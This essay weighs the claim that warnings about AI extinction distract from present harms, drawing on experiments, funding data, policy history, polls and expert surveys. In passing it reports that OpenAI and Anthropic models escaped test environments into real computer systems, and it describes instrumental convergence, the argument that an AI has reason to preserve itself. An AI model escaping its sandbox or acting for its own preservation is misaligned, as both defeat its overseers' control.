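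Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in wording or political slant would not affect the answers.

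Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that people might be confusing how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

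The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. An effect of +0.28 means readers' ratings were 0.28 points higher on average. The adjusted P-value accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
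| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
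| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants take existential risk more seriously, so they were paying attention. If talk of extinction reduced public concern about present harms, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks rose instead, though only one rise was significant after adjustment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

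The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. On its own, that result could reasonably suggest that extinction headlines make bias and misinformation seem less important, even if no less likely. The third experiment didn't reproduce the fall. Calculations from the P-values that Hoes and Gilardi report indicate that its results are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about a fifth of a point on any of the ten-point measures. But the gap between the two experiments' results is larger than chance easily explains. The second experiment included Britons and had each participant rate a single statement of each kind, while the third included only Americans, who rated every statement. Either difference might matter, but nobody has shown which does.

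Oddly, participants on average rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks and of AI's benefits. People who had human extinction clearly in mind seem unlikely to rate it no more significant than biased software. Perhaps most answers were near the top of the scale, or participants never pictured the catastrophe concretely. Either way, the impact question is the weakest of the three measures, which is a reason to give less weight to both the worrying result and the reassuring one.

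The study has limits that better questions wouldn't have removed. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered immediately, while the public has had years of warnings. A rating scale also lets people worry more about everything, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about facial recognition. The extinction headlines in the experiment didn't displace any other stories. Above all, a change of opinion among survey participants is several steps away from a change in a budget or a law. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more carefully than her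 paper's title does, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of AI hype, admitted when the study was published that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason. He considers individuals and the coalitions that influence policy separately, and thinks neither have been distracted.

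Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, examined the supposed trade-offs one at a time in an early essay, *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018). She conceded most to the critics on news coverage. She wrote that most articles about advanced AI were alarmist pieces in the style of *The Terminator*, which annoyed AI researchers and led some to reject the caricature without looking at the arguments. She would be "very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether" and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

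Editors didn't take her advice, but they didn't abandon present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks covered in news articles with those in a large database of research on AI risk. The news focused more on tangible effects on society, such as economic and environmental harm, misuse and misinformation, which ranked only seventh in the academic papers. The comparison can't show what journalists would have written without the extinction warnings, but it makes it hard to argue that those warnings had crowded everything else out of the news.

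### Money and researchers

Whether safety research takes money from ethics research depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with their money. Krakovna argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were particularly interested in advanced AI and would be unlikely to pay for work that had no bearing on it. She described the funding for the two fields as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme also paid for some work on current issues, such as AI's economic and legal effects.

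Her argument is plausible for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor. If it had never taken up AI, much of the money it spent on AI would probably have gone to other causes that effective altruists favour, such as health in poor countries, farm animal welfare or preventing pandemics. Those causes may have lost funding as a result, but the people who audit facial recognition probably did not.

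Grunewald checked whether grants to ethics organisations had shrunk after the warnings of spring 2023, and found that some had grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford had also given Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million for three years in 2021, and gave it $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, though they didn't say over what period.

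Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have settled some of these grants before the letters appeared. Both fields were also growing because ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI, and ethics organisations might have received more if extinction hadn't been in the news. The grants therefore rule out little more than a sudden collapse in ethics funding. They are three years old, and total funding for the two fields is hard to compare even now, since universities pay many ethics researchers and companies pay many safety researchers.

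Both fields are small beside the industry they study. According to the AI Index figures that Swoboda and colleagues cite, generative AI alone attracted $25.2 billion of investment in 2023. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk since 2016 total about 2% of that amount. In June 2026, Gebru complained about research funding in Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026). She said it had to be separated from corporations and the military, but didn't ask for the safety donors' money.

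Safety work is most likely to displace ethics work where one institution pays for both. A government with a fixed budget for research on AI risk, a university with one post to fill, or a company with one budget for responsible AI can give to safety what it would have given to ethics. Neither Krakovna nor Grunewald examined such cases. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, suspects something similar, writing that those who profit from the AI boom and those who profit from investment in AI safety are likely to be the same people. If the money for preventing AI disasters goes mainly to AI companies, independent critics of those companies will receive little of it.

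Krakovna thought in 2018 that AI safety was too small to have drawn a noticeable number of researchers away from other work. She also thought that AI safety and AI ethics attract different people, since those who care most about social justice are likely to work on algorithmic bias and those who care most about the long-term future are likely to work on superintelligence. Her point about size is out of date, and she didn't count how many researchers had switched. Her point about motives still seems right for people who arrive with strong convictions, but it applies less well to a machine learning student who wants to do something useful and takes the best-paid offer.

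### Room on the policy agenda

Politicians heard the warnings of 2023. *Big bang, low bar* mentions that existential risk had come up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and at the President's lectern in the European Parliament. It was a reply to an editorial in *Nature*, whose editors wanted talk of AI doomsday to stop. They worried that such talk would encourage a race between nations and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians could use talk of doomsday to distract from their failure to deal with existing problems.

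The policies and bills of the following months also covered present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned the same month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but present harms were still on the agenda at the height of the extinction debate.

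Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that existing national and international processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues accept that defence, comparing the meeting to a climate summit whose delegates discuss global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to others. The comparison is reasonable if those other processes do address the harms, but relying on national processes doesn't help people whose own government uses the biased system.

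Grunewald also tried to measure attention directly, using Google searches since January 2022. Interest in AI ethics and in most of its leading researchers and organisations was at least as high after the warnings as before. The arrival of ChatGPT could explain this, so he built a statistical model that tried to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. For most topics, the effect of existential risk was indistinguishable from zero. More interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with fewer searches about copyright. Grunewald admitted that the model was probably wrong, because things he hadn't measured could influence both kinds of search. He also works closer to AI safety than to AI ethics.

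California provided a stricter test in 2024, because Governor Gavin Newsom had to sign or veto bills. He signed several on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that it might burden the state's AI companies and that it neglected smaller, specialised systems, which could be just as dangerous. If either concern lost out that year, it was catastrophic risk. But one governor's decisions in one year don't establish a pattern, and a politician who is being lobbied may find it easier to sign a law against fake images than one that would restrict the state's richest companies.

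Critics continue to cite politicians whose attention has shifted. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, criticized a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The distraction hypothesis depends on attention being scarce, and a senator's time is scarce. Sanders also built his career on the grievances of working people, so ethics researchers have reason to care how he spends that time. But showing that the panel was a distraction would require knowing what he would have done instead. Bender and Hanna are right to complain if it replaced a hearing on workplace surveillance, but if it replaced work on drug prices, the total attention paid to AI increased.

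Safety researchers often go further and argue that concern about extinction and concern about present harms reinforce each other. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a politician who takes extinction seriously has to think about the many ways AI could go wrong, some of which involve harms that are already happening. Krakovna named technical problems that matter for both current and future systems, including interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). The Future of Life Institute, which republished her essay, announced in March 2026 that it would work with the state of Florida on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, neither of which has much to do with extinction.

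Journalists have also used the fear of catastrophe to draw attention to other harms. When doomsday warnings filled the news in September 2026, Jacobin published *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow about autonomous weapons, after reports that a Russian drone guided by AI had killed three Ukrainian civilians. Jacobin framed the weapons as something the doomsday debate had pushed aside, yet that debate gave its editors a reason to run the interview. Current Affairs, another left-wing magazine, based a case against corporate power on the companies' own warnings in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*.

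Addressing one set of worries does not always help with the other, however, and some policies force a choice. Cleaning bias and abuse out of training data helps people whom a model would otherwise insult, but Swoboda and colleagues grant that someone worried about extinction may consider it useless for preventing extinction. Restricting the most powerful models to a few closely watched companies might make a catastrophe less likely while giving those companies more of the power ethics researchers want to take from them.

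Talk of extinction can also shape policy less visibly, by influencing what a law covers. In AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of AI Now said that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation, asking for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that a law limited in this way could distract from current harms, but say that politicians had not taken that approach. Their evidence was from 2023 and 2024, and West was describing what OpenAI wanted rather than what it got, so both can be right.

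### Companies and liability

The most serious accusation is that companies deliberately talk about extinction to avoid answering for what their products do now. Gebru made the distraction argument in January 2024, in The Nation's *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*. The argument reached a larger audience in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called within days of each other for AI development to slow down, and Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years.

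On 1 October, Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but were marketing them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She said they were also lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to control it.

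She seems to reason that how people describe a product affects which law they think applies to it. Courts already know what to do when a faulty product hurts someone. But if legislators see a chatbot as the ancestor of a superhuman mind, they may conclude that ordinary law doesn't fit and turn for advice to the few people who claim to understand it, who also sell it. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), a podcast from November, Gebru described the warnings as a coded message that the machine god will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought the companies had stepped up this rhetoric because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts.

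Others made parts of the same case that autumn. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Lennard found it suspicious that the executives spoke just as people of different political persuasions were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. The accusation also came from the right. *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026) quotes the conservative journalist as saying that companies want control after Trump leaves office so that they can censor people and keep competitors out for decades. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was more moderate. He thought that Coxon had usefully revealed what people inside the companies believe and that AI poses many real risks, but that the constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse.

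One objection to the accusation is that frightening people is a strange way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries played down the dangers of their products, and that a company which persuades voters its technology might kill them risks stricter laws immediately. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, reported in July 2024, that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company trying to spread alarm would have little reason to do this. Critics can reply that a cynical company would encourage vague warnings about future machines, which can impress investors, but forbid specific disclosures about current products, which can lead to lawsuits.

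Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. This is some evidence against the theory that talk of doom attracts investors, but a fall over a few days doesn't show what executives expected. In Duran's podcast, Gebru links the warnings to the coming share sales, then says the companies are using the warnings as an excuse not to go ahead with the sales. If talk of doom serves the companies' interests whether or not they sell shares, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against her account.

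She also recounts an exchange that is at least as consistent with sincere belief as with marketing. In 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change was the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. Musk was not selling a chatbot then, and he has repeated the opinion for over a decade. People can sincerely believe something that is also good for business. Lennard sensibly sets aside the question of sincerity and argues that talk of extinction is convenient for the companies whether or not they believe it.

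AI companies' policy requests offer some evidence of their motives for warning about extinction. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout wrote that AI companies have sounded the alarm about catastrophe while asking for immunity from laws against collusion, a special regulator for AI alone, and a federal law that would override state laws. The request for immunity has a respectable explanation, since rivals who agreed to slow down together might be breaking competition law. The request for a special regulator is ambiguous, because governments often set up separate regulators for dangerous technologies, but a regulator that oversees only one industry is easier for that industry to capture. The request to override state laws is the hardest to explain by fear of extinction, because it could remove rules about present harms without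 replacing them.

The federal government's response that month was mild. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that on 29 September Trump signed voluntary safety standards with the heads or senior executives of several leading companies, including Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai. The agreement supports Gebru's claim that the industry was getting self-regulation. It gives less support to the claim that talk of extinction was the reason, because an administration proud of America's lead in AI might have preferred voluntary rules anyway. It also doesn't show that present harms were neglected in favour of future ones, since voluntary standards offer little protection against either.

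Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), who are on the ethics side, provide the most systematic evidence on how companies and governments justify regulatory capture. They analysed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of capture, such as efforts to frame the debate and contentious readings of privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires AI. None of these is about extinction, and companies usually make the first two arguments against safety rules too. The sample is small, and a company can use the fear of catastrophe even if it isn't the most common justification. Still, the industry seems to rely mostly on older arguments when it wants to escape regulation.

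Whatever their intentions, AI companies ask for different policies from the safety researchers whose warnings they repeat. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted a moratorium and liability for harm caused by AI, which is close to the opposite of what Gebru accuses the companies of seeking. A company that sincerely fears its next model can still accept liability for the one it sells now. Because the two groups share some staff and funding, they are easy to confuse, and safety researchers who work for AI companies can't expect outsiders to tell them apart without help. These researchers could make the difference clearer by saying publicly whether they support their employers' attempts to override state laws.

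## What the public, experts and officials think of warnings about catastrophic AI

Outsiders who mistake safety researchers for spokesmen of AI companies may think worse of them, but how much that matters depends on who the outsiders are. A movement can have a good reputation among voters and a bad one among politicians, or the reverse. Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is also different from trusting the people who warn of one, or being willing to do something about it. A voter may believe in the danger but think the people warning of it are trying to sell something, or may trust them completely and still never write to her representative.

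The claim that safety researchers hurt their cause by dismissing present harms is mainly about whether people trust those researchers, but pollsters have mostly asked whether people believe warnings about catastrophic AI.

### The weakest of six themes

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 people four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times.

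Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and below zero if they pick it as the least compelling more often.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, however they were worded, and those about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". This is slightly exaggerated, because people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

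Inequality, the theme closest to the traditional concerns of AI ethics, also did poorly, so the results don't show that AI ethics messages did better than AI safety messages. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test any messages about bias or surveillance. Safety researchers worry about AI-assisted weapons as well as about machines taking over, and the weapons messages did tolerably, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. The messages about jobs and children both involve harms that people can easily picture happening to their own family.

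Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result in roughly that way. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they borrowed these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that the explanations apply to AI. They also looked at Google searches, a crude measure of interest. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, but otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

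The researchers had a stake in the result. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, the think tank's page about the study, names the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State as its partners. The researchers' work is to mobilise the public, and they conclude that this is needed. They had also settled on jobs and relationships as promising themes after surveying about 10,000 people in five countries that June, so they were testing their own advice with messages they had written. But they had no reason to want existential risk to come last, because they fear an AI catastrophe themselves and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

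Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. The mental health theme averaged below zero because of a single message, which said AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the average was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also recruited participants through commercial online panels, which are usually opt-in and attract some careless respondents. In a test like this, careless answers are more likely to blur the differences between themes than to reverse their order, so the ranking is probably sound for the messages they tested.

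Although jobs were the winning theme, people in focus groups who cared deeply about their jobs seldom thought of the threat as political, and many considered it their own responsibility to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues nonetheless advise campaigners to start with harms people recognise and then ask for measures that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than superficial measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

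### Coxon's resignation

Less than a year later, a warning about extinction spread widely on X. Jacob Coxon, 27, announced there on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report.

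Coxon's argument was more specific than the headlines. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He said their researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise get there first. He also said private companies should not be making this decision alone. Apart from the superintelligence, much of this resembles what Gebru and her colleagues had been writing about AI companies for years.

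Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

By 25 September the thread had 173 million views, according to Johnston (2026) in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research as finding that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than in the past year. This comparison doesn't measure how important AI had become, and if its importance had hardly risen in the past year, even a modest rise in one week would have exceeded it. In the five-country survey of June 2025, people had ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Johnston sympathises with the safety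 advocates, and he was writing about the campaign that their opponents launched against them after Coxon's posts. Amodei, Altman and Musk also called for a slower pace that month, so we can't attribute all of the extra attention to Coxon.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. The warning's success in September 2026 makes that hard to believe, but it is compatible with their test results for several reasons.

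MaxDiff measures only which messages people prefer to others. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. If a message about jobs would persuade 40% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 30%, the extinction message would lose most comparisons but still bring in many signatures.

The test also measured average opinion, while a message's spread depends on the people who pass it on. A message that most readers ignore can reach far more people than one that most readers quite like. To take invented numbers, if one reader in ten forwards a well-liked message to five others, every 100 readers produce 50 new ones, then 25, and the message soon stops spreading. If 98% of readers ignore a message but the remaining 2% each forward it to 100 people, every 100 readers produce 200 new ones, then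 400, and the message keeps spreading until it runs out of people who haven't seen it.

Above all, participants in the test read an unattributed sentence, whereas Coxon was an insider who had given up his job at a company preparing to go public to deliver his message. That gave readers reason to think he meant it, and Hubinger's reply gave them another. The warning also came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Those incidents gave people a concrete example of losing control of AI, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought existential risk lacked. If they repeated their test now, existential risk might do better.

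None of this proves that the thread persuaded anyone. X counts views rather than people, and the count includes views by people who scrolled past the post in disgust.

### What the polls found

More Americans viewed AI negatively than positively even before they had heard of Coxon. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found this in all five recent surveys he compared. He used only surveys that had recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of young adults appeared to believe that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

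Roser published his comparison in November, but pollsters had finished four of the five surveys before Coxon resigned. One of them appears in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, which also reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Two polls from late September better reflect opinion after the resignation: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

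| Pollster | When in 2026 | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% more good than harm | Roser |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | Nearly 40% thought AI does more harm than good | Semafor |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively, 17% positively | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned | Pew Research Center |
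| *Coxon resigns* | *8 September* | | |
| Quinnipiac | September | 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good than harm | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly | Labow |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" | Roser |

Only Quinnipiac's results allow a direct comparison of opinion before and after the resignation. The share expecting more harm than good from AI went from 55% to 53%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026.

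In September, Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues, reviewing earlier polls, had found that about 60% of people were already concerned about losing control of AI, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar share eight days after the resignation. The questions were worded differently, so the figures can't establish whether belief rose. Most of the public seems to have believed in the risk before September without thinking about it much, and Coxon probably affected their attention more than their beliefs.

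Concern about catastrophe has not made people forget other harms. In an AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that his main worry was self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, a month after the doomsday headlines. Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more people were worried that AI was moving too fast, and that the shares expecting it to harm the environment and schools had risen sharply. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's experimental findings.

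When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Safety researchers work on both dangers, but their work on autonomous agents, which fewer respondents put first, distinguishes them most from everyone else.

Liberals and conservatives are also increasingly divided. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figure was 61% for liberals and still 44% for conservatives. The ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction has appeared mostly in places that liberals read. If it had discredited the warnings, liberals' worry should have fallen or stayed the same. Liberals might have become even more worried without the complaint, and the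 Trump administration's friendliness to the industry may have added to their worry, but the complaint hasn't stopped them from believing in the risk.

Willingness to act is harder to judge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and none of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over AI or give up an evening for it.

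### What AI researchers think

Safety researchers' standing among other AI researchers affects recruitment and the credibility of their warnings, because reporters and politicians ask those other researchers whether the danger is real. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with estimates from the audience of a debate at Harvard, whose mean was 50.5% before the debate began. People who attend a debate about a risk are not typical, and the same is true to some degree of people who answer surveys about it.

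Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the reasons behind such estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of those who replied, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and a tenth were safety researchers. He had found most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that funded him.

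In this group, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger deserves research and that the people who talk about it most are exaggerating.

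Field found that many respondents did not know the basic arguments. One of these is instrumental convergence, the claim in Häggström's case for alarm that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name.

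Respondents who knew the arguments were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Field's evidence for this conclusion is weak, though safety researchers might find the conclusion comforting. People who are already worried are more likely to read the literature, so the worry may have come first. The sample also included safety researchers, who both knew the terms and feared the risk. Their answers strengthen the correlation without showing whether it holds among the other respondents. Even so, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks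 are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field also had the respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people got that far, and a short passage can teach only a little, so he could have missed a real effect. But if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect a clear explanation to change opinions more.

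Some respondents had objections that reading more about instrumental convergence would not address. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that the pressing problem was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought that people worry too much about rogue AI and too little about slow damage to society, such as rising inequality. Both views are close to those of the AI ethics community. Field printed only a selection of answers, so we don't know how many respondents shared these views.

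His survey, published in February 2025, is also getting old. In it, 42% of respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of them have probably changed their minds after the advances of the past two years.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a larger, more recent study that also covers present harms. In late 2025, 272 experts from different countries rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants can reconsider their answers after seeing other people's. They thought that if things carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If governments and companies took practical precautions, they thought five would remain above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality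 and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

The AI safety community typically worries about dangerous capabilities and weapons, the AI ethics community about environmental harm and inequality, and both about concentrated power. These experts evidently didn't feel they had to choose between the two sets of concerns. But "catastrophe" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Nvidia's current quarterly revenue. An expert could expect unemployment to cause such a loss without believing that AI threatens anybody's life, so the study doesn't show that experts fear extinction.

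### What officials have said

The available evidence of what politicians think is mostly their public statements, which they choose with voters in mind. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He argued, as quoted in Fortune, that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity. Sanders was already concerned, having held a panel on the existential threat of AI in May, but the resignation gave him an insider's testimony to cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it has rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing.

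President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. According to Johnston, the White House also reposted a message from a Pentagon account saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". The message accused the people giving the warnings of being un-American. It didn't address the risk itself or accuse them of neglecting workers or the victims of biased software.

Sanders was already sympathetic and Trump was already hostile, so their statements are weak evidence of what the officials in between think. Those officials have some reason to listen. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling it. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician of either party could therefore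 try to win voters over on the issue. Whether such a politician would ask a safety researcher, an ethics researcher or a company lobbyist for advice depends on whom they trust. Legislators and their staff would be more likely to discuss that candidly in confidential interviews than on television.

### Trust in the people who give the warnings

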